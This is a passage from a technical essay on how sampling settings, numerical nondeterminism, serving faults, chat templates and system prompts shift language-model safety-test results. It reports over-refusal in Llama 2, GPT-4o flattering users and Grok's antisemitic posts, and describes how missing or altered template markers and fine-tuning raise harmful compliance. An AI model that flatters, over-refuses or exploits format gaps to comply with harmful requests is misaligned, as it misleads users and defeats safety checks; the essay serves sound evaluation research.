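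But the majority label is a poor target for a safety test. In the two-token example at temperature 1, the model complies with the harmful request about once in eight attempts, yet a majority of five replies would be refusals 98.6% of the time. A method that reliably recovers the majority label would therefore label this request safe. The share of unsafe replies is more informative, though estimating it takes more runs when failures are rare. Users can also repeat a request. Across the 454 model-request pairs for which Larsen saw at least one compliant reply, the median expected number of attempts before compliance was 2.

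### Should safety tests use temperature zero?

Many evaluators avoid random draws by setting the temperature to 0 (greedy decoding). Islam and colleagues did so when they tested 18 models on BanglaSafe, their benchmark of 879 prompts about harms specific to Bangladesh, with a top-p of 1.0 and no system prompt. They used greedy decoding to isolate the model's decision from sampling noise, but still calculated confidence intervals that allow for related prompts.

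Greedy decoding suits BanglaSafe, which compares different ways of making the same kind of request. Its main finding is that models gave harmful or partly harmful replies to 63.3% of prompts in formal, newspaper-style Bengali but to 45.8% in colloquial Bengali. With random sampling, a small part of that gap could be luck. Greedy decoding removes this randomness without requiring five or ten runs per prompt, but the gap might be different at the temperatures people use.

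Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, also tested at temperature 0, but on a much larger scale, with 121 models and 46 tests of safety, security and privacy. They ran each prompt once per model, with a limit of 2,048 tokens, to reflect "real-world single-query deployment scenarios". One test, which measures whether a model contradicts itself, ran at temperature 1 because it needs varied replies.

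The reason Deniz and colleagues give is a better argument for running each prompt once than for greedy decoding. A user may ask only once, but the reply is usually sampled at random. The default temperature of Qwen3.8-27B, for instance, is 1.0. The team left the providers' content filters on to test systems as users encounter them, and by the same logic it should have used the sampler settings users encounter. Providers also have to consider more than a single query, because a failure that occurs in one reply out of a thousand will reach someone on a busy service.

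Greedy decoding also hides how close a model came to complying. Suppose the refusal token's logit exceeds the compliance token's by 0.1 in one model, 2 in another and 6 in a third. All three refuse under greedy decoding and get the same score, so a safety team couldn't use the test to tell them apart. At temperature 1, they comply in 47.5%, 11.9% and 0.2% of replies. Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk, because it treats failure as certain when a model is only slightly more likely to answer a request than refuse it.

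The objection is stronger for some reasoning models. The aiXamine tests included DeepSeek-R1, which tends to loop under greedy decoding. The 2,048-token limit is also a problem because a reasoning model can use all of it before beginning its answer.

Temperature 0 is therefore a sensible choice for comparing prompts, or for checking whether a new checkpoint behaves differently. A claim about how often a product gives harmful replies needs several runs per prompt at the product's own settings. Evaluators who can do only one greedy run should say that their figure describes the model's most likely reply, and they could resample a small part of the test set to see how much the rate changes.

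### Why greedy decoding still varies

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw, but the same request can still produce different replies, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In bfloat16, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078, so any result between them rounds to the nearer one. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 1 to 0.0016 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give the same answer.

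Differences of this size matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, two greedy runs on the same question produced different probabilities at the same point in the reply. The first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The runs therefore chose different words, and the model continued from different text in each.

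The order of additions can change because servers process requests in batches. Kernels, the small programs that carry out each calculation on a graphics card, split long sums into blocks, and how they split them can depend on the batch size. As LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains, a request may share its batch with other users' requests, so its result can vary between runs. The reply to a greedy request can therefore depend on how busy the server is, which users cannot control and few would think to declare.

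In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Thinking Machines Lab concludes that nondeterminism in LLM inference comes mainly from changing server load, which changes the batch size, and that services running on CPUs or Google's TPUs have the same problem. A popular explanation instead blames the unpredictable order in which the parallel parts of a graphics card finish their work. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a simple test of that explanation, in which a graphics card multiplies the same two 2,048-by-2,048 matrices 1,000 times in bfloat16. Every result is identical to the last bit, although the card works in parallel.

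Thinking Machines Lab released replacement kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and SGLang's deterministic mode builds on them. Suiche notes in *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* that such kernels are somewhat slower. An evaluator can accept a slower run more easily than a company serving customers can, so a safety test may well use the deterministic mode while the product does not. The test would then be repeatable, but its configuration would differ from the product's.

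Yuan and colleagues measured how much these effects change test scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding in vLLM on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of graphics card, two or four cards, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They ran each set-up in bfloat16, float16 (also 16-bit, but with finer rounding than bfloat16) and a 32-bit format. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points.

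| Model | AIME 2024, bfloat16 | AIME 2024, float16 | AIME 2024, 32-bit | MATH500, bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 |

The often-quoted 9% is the first entry. It is a standard deviation, not the gap between the best and worst set-up, and it comes from a very small test. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and a standard deviation of 9.15 points is a little under three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model varied by about one point. The two reasoning models varied more on AIME than the other two, probably because their long replies contain more near-ties and give an early difference more text in which to grow.

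The text was much less stable than the scores. On MATH500, over 90% of the Qwen-based reasoning model's bfloat16 replies diverged at some point between set-ups, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. But 32-bit arithmetic doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues' compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit inference and kept divergence below 3.4%.

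Repeated sampling also reduces the variation between set-ups. When Yuan and colleagues sampled the Qwen-based reasoning model in bfloat16 at a temperature of 0.7, its average AIME score had a standard deviation across six set-ups of 1.7 points with 16 runs per problem and 0.4 points with 64. They recommend either many sampled runs with error bars or a single greedy run in 32-bit arithmetic.

None of these engine studies measured safety. Yuan and colleagues measured accuracy and reply length in mathematics and programming, while Thinking Machines Lab and LMSYS studied whether outputs repeat. A refusal usually comes early and is often short, so rounding errors have fewer tokens over which to build up than in a long calculation. When the refusal token leads by 2, as in the example at the start, a small rounding difference won't change the outcome.

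Larsen's greedy runs, which used vLLM in bulk with no special settings for determinism, provide direct evidence on safety. Llama 3.1 8B gave byte-identical replies across all five seeds for 73.4% of requests, compared with only 17.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The safety label flipped for only 5.1% of requests with Llama and 9.2% with Qwen, so most changes in wording did not affect the label.

Some of those flips came from the judge rather than the model. In at least 9 of the 81 requests that flipped for Qwen 2.5 7B under greedy decoding, the five replies were identical but the judge labeled them differently. Larsen had not set a temperature for the judge, so it ran at its provider's default of 1.0. Because the judge is also a language model, a declaration of the harness should include its inference configuration. Numerical differences probably still flip a few borderline refusals, but there is no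 evidence that they consistently raise or lower the overall rate of unsafe replies.

### Three serving faults at Anthropic

Rounding differences arise even when an engine works as intended, but engines and servers can also have faults. In August and September 2025, three faults overlapped at Anthropic, which serves its Claude models on several kinds of hardware. Anthropic explained that each fault "produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates" (quoted in InfoQ, 2025), which made users' complaints hard to trace to a cause.

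One fault was a routing error involving the context window, the amount of text a model can take in. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes one fault to a performance optimization that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear. Some users who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from August 25 to 28 and Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change. It did not affect the same models on other companies' platforms.

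The last fault was in approximate top-k, a step that finds the most probable tokens but gives up some exactness for speed. On August 25 Anthropic released new token selection code that exposed a hidden error in the compiler, which translates programs for Google's TPU chips. InfoQ reports that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

These accounts describe the quality of replies but give no refusal rates, so we don't know whether the faults made any model less safe. They could have, because a server that sometimes gives high probability to an unlikely token could pick a compliance token to which the model itself gave very low probability. A safety test through Anthropic's own service in the last week of August could have measured the model together with one of these faults, which a test of the same model through another platform could have missed.

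No list of declared settings would have revealed the difference, because the model's name and the caller's temperature and top-p could have been the same before, during and after the faults. Reporting the date and time of the run and the platform that served it would help, because a later reader could compare them with the provider's record of incidents. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. These tests catch visible corruption, but a small change in how often a model refuses would leave every reply looking normal, and only repeated safety tests on the live service would be likely to find it.

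## How chat templates and system prompts change safety results

The chat template and system prompt change the text the model reads, $r_c(x)$ in the notation above, so the same request can reach the same checkpoint as different text. Sampler settings, by contrast, affect the reply after the model has read its input.

Changing the chat template can affect whether a model refuses harmful requests. Developers train a model to refuse by showing it harmful requests together with refusals, or by rewarding it for refusing, and they normally format all these examples with one template. This makes refusal more likely after text in that format. The training may never have covered other formats, so nobody can be sure in advance that the model will refuse the same request in one of them.

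Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, tested a similar idea with grammar instead of templates. They trained a base version of Llama 3.1 8B on a mix of data whose safety examples were all commands, then tried each harmful request ten times. The model never complied when the request was a command, but it complied at least once with 85% of the same requests in another grammatical form. Training on safety examples in several forms cut that figure to 8%, but raised the figure for commands from 0 to 23%.

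The same team also studied the internal activations of models that developers had already trained for safety. A simple classifier could use these activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones with about 70% accuracy in every grammatical form. The models therefore seem to have represented the harm about equally well in each form, even though they refused some forms much less often. Template markers could plausibly affect refusals in a similar way, since they appear in every training example.

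In *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), reasoning models remained sensitive to formatting after both standard and specialized safety training. The paper's own method, which trains a model to respond consistently across formats, reduced this sensitivity. It also lowered the refusal rate on harmless requests from 48.67% under standard fine-tuning to 33.67%.

### Four changes that a declaration can hide

A report that names only the model and its chat format can hide wrong role markers. A harness written for one model may keep that model's markers when someone uses it to test another. The prompt still contains the question, and the new model usually answers it, so the mistake is easy to miss.

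The harness may also apply no template. A vLLM server has a chat endpoint that formats messages with the template and a text endpoint that passes the prompt to the model unchanged. An evaluator who uses the text endpoint and forgets to add the template's markers tests the model on a request with no chat formatting.

A default system prompt added by the chat template can be hard to notice. When the caller supplies no system prompt, the template released with Qwen2.5 inserts one that identifies the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud. A tester who reports "no system prompt" has described the request correctly, but the model's input still contained one.

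Finally, someone may edit the template after release. In *Update chat template*, pcuenq changed the template in one of Meta's Llama 3.2 repositories to accept a user-supplied system prompt together with an image. Meta merged the change, though its reviewer recommended leaving the system prompt out unless the request also specifies tools. In *Update for correct tool use system prompt*, ricklamers pointed out that the system prompt implied by the Llama 3.1 template might be wrong, and a maintainer replied that an update was under consideration. Such edits can fix real faults, but results from before and after an edit may be based on different inputs.

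Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, measured the effect of missing markers. They mainly studied distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, but they also tested the small models before distillation. The table gives the share of harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, to which these unmodified models replied unsafely.

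| Model | Full template | Without start and end markers | Without role markers | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.18% | 16.38% | 22.31% | 35.69% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.56% | 15.69% | 17.81% | 14.50% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17.69% | 32.44% | 48.75% | 32.13% |

Llama's unsafe replies nearly tripled without a template, while Gemma's rose by only 3 points. Qwen's results were worst when the team removed only the role markers, so a partly correct template can be less safe than none. If the team used Qwen's template unchanged, the full version also included the default system prompt, and losing that prompt may explain some of the difference.

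The effect was smaller on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests. Removing the template raised the share of unsafe replies from 26.72% to 35.15% for Llama, from 16.04% to 19.92% for Gemma and from 36.29% to 44.92% for Qwen. All three models are small and date from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to the effect on a current large model. The effect also varied by model and test, which makes it hard to correct a published figure for a template error.

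### Lyu and colleagues' early experiments

The best-known early experiments on this subject are in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao et al., 2024), which examines why models that refuse harmful requests often become less safe after fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) on harmless data. The experiments mainly used the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat (2023), fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

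The team used five templates. Two were plain text without Llama's chat markers, two included the markers, and the fifth included both the markers and Meta's recommended safety prompt, which asks the model to be helpful, respectful and honest and to avoid harmful content. To measure safety, they sent 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, an existing test, and 400 from their own harder set, DirectHarm4. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

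Before any fine-tuning, the same weights gave these results:

| Template | Harmful replies, DirectHarm4 | Harmful replies, AdvBench | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal text, no chat markers | 11.75% | 0.19% | 15.31% |
| Alpaca format, no chat markers | 16.25% | 0.19% | 9.10% |
| Chat markers only | 2.75% | 0.19% | 20.32% |
| Alpaca format inside chat markers | 4.75% | 0.00% | 20.62% |
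| Chat markers and safety prompt | 0.00% | 0.00% | 6.52% |

On DirectHarm4, the number of harmful replies ranged from 0 to 65 out of 400, depending on the template. On AdvBench, no template led to more than one harmful reply out of 520. An evaluator who used only AdvBench could have concluded that the template made no difference to safety.

The safety prompt also reduced the share of mathematics problems the model solved from 20.32% to 6.52%. The trade-off was much better for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the same prompt cut harmful replies on DirectHarm4 from 27.25% to 0.75% and lowered the mathematics score only from 71.11% to 69.45%.

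Lyu and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat with each template and tested each resulting model with all of them. When they used the safety prompt in both training and testing, harmful replies on DirectHarm4 rose from 0% to 18.08%. When they trained with only the chat markers and added the safety prompt for the test, the rate was 1.08%. The model still solved 30.00% of the mathematics problems, compared with 33.51% when the safety prompt was used in both. They therefore recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one at deployment.

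The mismatch between training and deployment formats made the model safer here because the mathematics training contained no refusals. That training taught the model to comply with any request in its format, so a different format at deployment moved requests away from this new habit and closer to the older habit of refusing. This is consistent with the argument about unfamiliar formats, since in both cases a behaviour was strongest in the format in which the model had learned it.

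These models are now mainly of historical interest, but Budathoki and colleagues found the same pattern in distillation. Training in the chat format generally damaged refusals more than training on plain text, and made Gemma more sensitive to the template. Omitting the template raised the original model's rate of unsafe replies on SORRY-Bench by about 4 points. After distillation in the chat format, omitting it raised the rate by 20 points, from 51.36% to 71.51%. A company that fine-tunes a model therefore can't assume that its version tolerates template errors as well as the original did.

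### System prompts mostly change willingness to refuse

When a system prompt makes a model refuse more harmful requests, the model may have become better at recognizing harm, or it may just be refusing more of everything. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) separates these two effects using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise.

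Let $H$ be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and $F$ the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and about 84% becomes 1. Two numbers then describe the model's refusals:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad k = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,].$$

The first, $d'$, measures how well refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The second, $k$, is the threshold for refusing, and a lower value means that the model refuses more readily. (Gupta and Tanwisuth write $c$ for this threshold, but $c$ stands for the configuration here.)

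Researchers wrote 72 system prompts covering eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking about unclear ones. They tested the prompts on 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average $k$ was 0.302 with prompts that put refusal first and 0.553 with prompts that put answering first, and it was higher with the answering prompts for all 13 models. The average $d'$ changed much less across priorities, from 2.25 for prompts about evidence to 2.46 for the answering prompts. It varied far more between models, from 0.98 to 4.08.

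For a model with a $d'$ of 2.36, which is close to the average, moving $k$ from 0.553 to 0.302 raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 73% to 81%, and refusals of safe requests from about 4% to 7%. If a report gave only the figures for unsafe requests, the second prompt would look like a pure improvement.

More detailed instructions had a similar effect. Replacing vague prompts with ones that stated conditions for refusing lowered $k$ from 0.506 to 0.435, and a default rule for doubtful cases lowered it to 0.363. Neither change reliably improved $d'$.

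The evidence is much weaker for the newest models. Ten open models received 850 requests, but Gupta and Tanwisuth gave the three leading commercial models only 28 to 30 because of the cost. The main pattern held when they restricted every model to the same 28 requests, but only eight of those were unsafe, so one changed answer among the eight moves a model's $H$ by 12.5 points. The judge was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a human rater agreed with its final labels on 72 of 105 replies.

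Figures from *PsychoSafe* (2026) fit the same pattern. Without further training, a safety-oriented system prompt raised one model's refusals from 59.0% to 78.5% of the 200 unsafe requests in the XSTest benchmark (39 more) and from 13.2% to 24.0% of the 250 safe ones (27 more). By the formulas above, $d'$ rose only from 1.34 to 1.50, while $k$ fell from 0.44 to −0.04.

When all the requests are harmless, a safety prompt can only make results worse, by causing needless refusals. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) compares prompts that favour helpfulness, safety or a balance of the two on three sets of harmless requests that look dangerous. The prompts that favoured safety increased refusals, though never to 100%.

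System prompts in real products also tell a model which subjects to cover. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tests whether assistants built for one purpose refuse requests outside it. In one experiment, the researchers added the eight paragraphs of a system prompt one at a time. Accuracy on the assistant's proper subject hardly changed, staying between 96% and 99% for Llama 3.3 70B, but refusals of off-topic requests changed substantially. For Qwen3 30B, refusals of disguised off-topic requests rose from 2.50% to 23.52%. Off-topic requests are not necessarily harmful, but a company that shortens a prompt to save money could substantially change what its assistant refuses without its usual quality tests detecting any difference.

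### Public cases in which the prompt changed

Meta's release of Llama 2 in July 2023 is an early example. According to Lyu and colleagues, all evaluations of Llama 2-Chat in Meta's technical report used the safety prompt. Users soon complained that the model refused harmless requests. A commentary from the time, *Llama We Doing This Again?*, called a claimed false-refusal rate of 0.05% clearly untrue.

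In August 2023, Meta announced that it would stop using the system prompt by default because of this feedback, explaining that overly broad instructions to be cautious can cause false refusals. Meta kept the prompt as an example for people who wanted to experiment, and advised developers to continue using safety classifiers.

The decision to drop the prompt looks reasonable given Lyu and colleagues' table, where doing so added 11 harmful replies out of 400 and tripled the mathematics score. But anyone who downloaded Llama 2-Chat after the change and used the new default was running a configuration that the technical report's safety results did not describe, even though the weights and the model's name had not changed.

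After an update made GPT-4o flatter its users in 2025, OpenAI changed the system prompt as an emergency fix. Willison compared the old and new prompts and found that the new one told the model to be direct and avoid flattery. OpenAI later confirmed that the new prompt was a temporary workaround while it restored the earlier model. For a short time, the prompt and the checkpoint were both changing, and a tester who recorded only "GPT-4o" could not have separated their effects. Willison (2025) also notes that OpenAI used a system prompt to create an entire tutoring feature for ChatGPT.

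xAI has twice blamed instructions, not the model, for the conduct of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. In May 2025, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI stated that someone had made an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt on May 14, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to prevent employees from changing them without review.

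In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologized and attributed the posts to an update in code that runs before the model. It said the update was independent of the underlying language model. For 16 hours, outdated code had added instructions that made Grok more likely to echo users' posts, including extremist ones. After experiments, xAI identified several lines as responsible, including instructions to match the tone of a post and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct.

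Both explanations come from xAI, which had a reason to blame an instruction rather than the model. The model must also have been capable of writing such posts, since a few lines of instructions were enough to produce them. If xAI's account is right, however, no safety test of the checkpoint with its usual prompt would have predicted what users saw. The July case also suggests that publishing a system prompt isn't enough, because other code can add instructions before the text reaches the model.

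### Why documents should include a hash of the template

*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) shows that altering a template can change a model's behavior without changing its weights, even when the alteration is too small for most readers to notice. It also reports that, of eight open models, only four had papers that described the template used in fine-tuning, and only five had a template configuration in their Hugging Face repository.

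A chat template can change slightly while keeping its name, so the name alone doesn't identify the exact text used. In a repository of converted Llama 2 weights, clayp's *Further update with slight improvements to the prompt template* proposed adding a start-of-text marker and removing the written-out system message from a section headed "Prompt template: Llama-2-Chat", without changing the heading. Two testers who copied the template from that page, one before such an edit and one after, could both have truthfully declared "Llama-2-Chat format". Based on Lyu and colleagues' figures, removing the safety prompt alone could change a result from 0% to 2.75%.

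A published hash of the chat template file lets anyone with a copy check in seconds whether it matches, because changing even one character changes the hash. A hash of the weights usually doesn't cover the template, which tends to be in a separate file. A repository commit covers it only if the inference engine uses the repository's copy. Converted files for llama.cpp usually contain their own copy of the template, which doesn't change if the developer later corrects the original.

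Deleting a comment from the chat template changes the template's hash without changing the model's input, so a mismatch is a reason to compare the files but doesn't prove that a result is invalid. The hash also doesn't cover a system prompt that the caller supplies or a date that the template inserts, so the minimum declaration includes a rendered request as well.

### When a deployer replaces the system prompt

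Suppose a bank builds a customer assistant on an open model. It uses the developer's checkpoint and template but replaces the default system prompt with its own instructions about accounts and loans. The developer measured the rate of unsafe replies with the default prompt, $R(w, c_0)$. The bank's customers face $R(w, c_1)$, the rate for a system the developer did not test.

The evidence doesn't support treating earlier safety results as worthless whenever the system prompt changes. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's tests, the model made far more difference than the prompt to how well refusals separated unsafe requests from safe ones, so a developer's results can still help the bank choose between models. Such a strict view would also mean that hardly any published safety result applied to a real product, because developers build these models so that customers can write system prompts, and almost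 every product has its own.

The bank should be more careful with the actual rates. System prompts reliably moved the refusal threshold, but the 72 prompts in that study were short and mostly about safety or handling instructions. None gave the model a personality, a sales target or several pages of company policy. Gupta and Tanwisuth leave open whether their findings extend to deployed systems, where prompts combine several aims with conversation history and retrieved documents. xAI's July 2025 account suggests that instructions about tone alone can have serious effects.

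The effect of the bank's changes also depends on which system prompt, if any, the developer used in testing. If the tests relied on a safety prompt, as Meta's did for Llama 2, deleting it removes something that contributed to the result. If the developer tested without a system prompt, adding instructions about loans could make the model more or less safe.

Meta's technical report *Llama 2* (2023) acknowledged that the company's tests could not cover every scenario and told application developers to run safety tests for their own uses. That is reasonable advice, because only the deployer knows the final prompt. But a deployer can't tell how far its configuration differs from the tested one unless the model developer has published the prompt used in the tests.

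Developers could make the deployer's job easier by testing with no system prompt, with their default prompt and with a few prompts typical of real products, and publishing each result. Their safety claim could cover that set of prompts and lead with the worst result. The bank would still need its own test, using both harmful and harmless requests, because a higher refusal rate could just mean that more customers get no help. The bank's documentation could then name the developer's checkpoint and test prompt, identify the bank's own prompt by a hash, and report the two sets of results separately.

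## When a safety result carries over to an untested configuration

A bank that gives an open model its own system prompt has the developer's safety results for a configuration it doesn't run. A result transfers if it also holds in a configuration that nobody tested. Let $c_0$ be the tested configuration and $c$ the one in use. The argument for transfer has two premises and a conclusion:

$$R(w,c_0) \le e, \qquad R(w,c) - R(w,c_0) \le d, \qquad \text{so} \quad R(w,c) \le e + d.$$

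Here $e$ is the measured bound, an upper limit on the rate of unsafe replies in $c_0$, and $d$ is the transfer bound, the most that moving to $c$ can add to that rate. If $e$ is 1% and $d$ is 2 percentage points, the rate in $c$ is at most 3%. If each bound holds with 95% confidence, the conclusion holds with at least 90% confidence, because the two 5% chances of error add up to at most 10%.

The arithmetic is sound, so any challenge must concern the evidence for each bound. Ordinary safety evaluations support only $e$. Comparing two configurations that fit the same declaration doesn't establish $d$ for the others, because it shows only the least that results can differ, and $d$ must limit the most they can differ.

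### What 300 clean trials establish

Suppose a tester sends 300 harmful requests to a model in $c_0$ and gets no unsafe replies. If the true rate is $r$ and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-r)^{300}$. That chance falls to 5% when

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.99\%,$$

so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of trials and gives almost the same answer.

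The trials have to be independent. Sending 30 requests ten times each also produces 300 replies, but a model that firmly refuses a request will refuse it all ten times. With greedy decoding, the repeats add almost no information.

The tester also has to say which requests the 1% applies to. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions, and the same distinction applies to unsafe replies. A bound holds for the larger population only if the tester drew the 300 requests from it at random, and many safety benchmarks are hand-picked. NIST's report AI 800-3 uses statistical models that separate the sources of variation in a score. An evaluator could include the configuration as a source, but could estimate its effect only from configurations that someone had run.

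More trials in $c_0$ don't help with this. With 3,000 clean trials the measured bound falls to about 0.1%, but the tester still has no evidence about the bank's system prompt.

### Identical outputs and similar probabilities

Comparing the two configurations' replies gives the most direct support for a transfer bound. If the replies to each request are byte-identical, any consistent judge will give them the same label, so $d$ is zero for the compared requests.

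For other requests, the tester again needs a random sample. If all 300 requests in the sample receive identical replies in both configurations under greedy decoding, then with 95% confidence, replies differ for less than about 1% of the population. The rate of unsafe replies can't change by more than the share of requests whose replies differ, so $d$ is at most about 1 percentage point. This bound may not hold for someone who searches for unusual requests, because such requests can be far more common in their traffic than in the sample.

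Byte comparison is also stricter than necessary. Yuan and colleagues found that the wording of replies can change widely while scores barely move. The bank can't use the method, since a new system prompt will usually change the wording even if it doesn't change which requests the model refuses.

A tester could instead compare probabilities. The total variation distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over replies is

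$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|.$$

It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ can give to any set of replies. The unsafe replies are one such set, so the distance, averaged over requests, is a valid transfer bound. Suppose the two configurations' next-token distributions differ by at most $\delta$ after every possible beginning of a reply. For replies of up to $n$ tokens,

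$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le 1 - (1-\delta)^n \le n\delta.$$

With a $\delta$ of 0.001 and 500 tokens, the simple bound $n\delta$ is 0.5 and the tighter one is 0.39. A model with a measured rate of 1% could therefore have a rate of 40% in the new configuration and still satisfy the tighter bound. To guarantee a $d$ of 2 points by the simple bound, $\delta$ would have to be 0.00004 or less.

The true change is probably much smaller, because the bound assumes that every small difference pushes the model towards an unsafe reply, and there is no obvious reason why rounding errors would do that. But this is only a reason to expect a small change, and anyone who relies on it in a safety claim should say so.

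Small differences in logits don't always produce a small $\delta$. When two tokens are nearly tied, a small change can make greedy decoding switch from one to the other, and top-p can similarly include or exclude a token near its threshold. Testers therefore have to compare probabilities after applying the sampler settings. A new template or system prompt changes the text the model reads from the start, so there is no general reason to expect $\delta$ to be small.

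### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test compares the configurations' failure rates directly. The tester chooses a margin, such as 2 percentage points, and assumes that the rates differ by at least that much until the data rule it out. An ordinary significance test assumes that the rates are the same, so a test with a small sample can find "no significant difference" even when the real difference is large.

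Let $p$ be the failure rate in both configurations and $m$ the margin. With a 5% chance of wrongly declaring equivalence and an 80% chance of correctly declaring it, the number of prompts needed in each configuration is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2p(1-p)\,(1.645 + 1.282)^2}{m^2}.$$

At a failure rate of 5% and a margin of 2 points, this comes to about 2,030. The table lists the numbers for some other designs at the same failure rate.

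| Design | Margin | Prompts per configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out a difference in either direction | 2 points | 2,030 |
| Rule out only an increase | 2 points | 1,470 |
| Rule out a difference in either direction | 1 point | 8,140 |
| Either direction, same prompts in both configurations, labels disagree on 4% of them | 2 points | 860 |

The transfer argument needs only the second design, because the argument still holds if the new configuration is safer than expected. Sending the same prompts to both configurations reduces the number of prompts needed, especially when the model tends to fail on the same requests in each.

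However, all these designs require the tester to run the new configuration, which is then no longer untested. A tester with 2,030 labelled replies from $c$ can use them to estimate the failure rate of $c$ to within about 1 point, and does not need to reason from $c_0$.

Equivalence tests are still useful when the original evidence took a lot of work to gather. Suppose experts spent weeks probing a model in $c_0$, and the developer wants to upgrade the inference engine without repeating their work. An automated test can compare the old and new engines with little effort. The developer then has to assume that a change with no effect on the automated test would also have no effect on the experts' findings.

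Lyu and colleagues' five templates for Llama 2-Chat would have passed a 2-point equivalence test on AdvBench, although their results on DirectHarm4 differed widely. An equivalence test needs requests difficult enough to reveal any differences between configurations.

### Worst cases and external safeguards

A tester can run several configurations and report the highest failure rate instead of estimating $d$. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests worst-case statistics for risk assessment and averages for typical performance. The guide mainly covers capability tests and excludes refusal tests, but the distinction applies equally well to refusal tests.

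The highest measured rate can be treated as an upper bound for an untested configuration only if there is reason to think the worst configuration was among those tested. Testing the most extreme settings isn't enough, since the models Larsen tested complied least often at the highest temperature, and one of the models Budathoki and colleagues tested was less safe with a partly correct template than with none.

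Testing more configurations also weakens the bound on each one, because there are more chances for one to pass by luck. If 30 configurations each pass 300 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that all 30 failure rates are below about 2.1%. For a single configuration, the bound would be 1%.

External safeguards can reduce the effect of a change on users. If an output filter blocks a share $b$ of unsafe replies, unsafe replies reach users at a rate of $(1-b)\,R(w,c)$. With a filter that blocks 95%, a rise in the model's rate from 1% to 11% raises the rate for users from 0.05% to 0.55%. If every reply were unsafe, 5% would reach users.

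This works only if the deployer keeps the filter on and doesn't relax it. Even if the filter stays the same, $b$ may change. The filter's developer measured $b$ on replies from one configuration, and a new system prompt could produce replies in another language or format that the filter catches less often.

### A screen of speculative decoding

Knowing how a configuration change works can also support the claim that a safety result carries over. If the mechanism implies that outputs should stay the same, a tester can check that the software follows it. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) does this for a common way of speeding up inference.

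In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large target model checks them together, which is faster than generating each token with the target model alone. The draft model has its own safety training, or none, so a deployer might reasonably worry that it could affect the final reply.

The strict form of checking, rejection sampling, prevents this mathematically. Let $p_i$ be the target model's probability for token $i$ and $b_i$ the draft model's. The engine accepts a proposed token with probability $\min(1, p_i/b_i)$. If it rejects the token, it draws another from the tokens to which the target gives more probability than the draft does, in proportion to the excess. The overall chance of token $i$ is then

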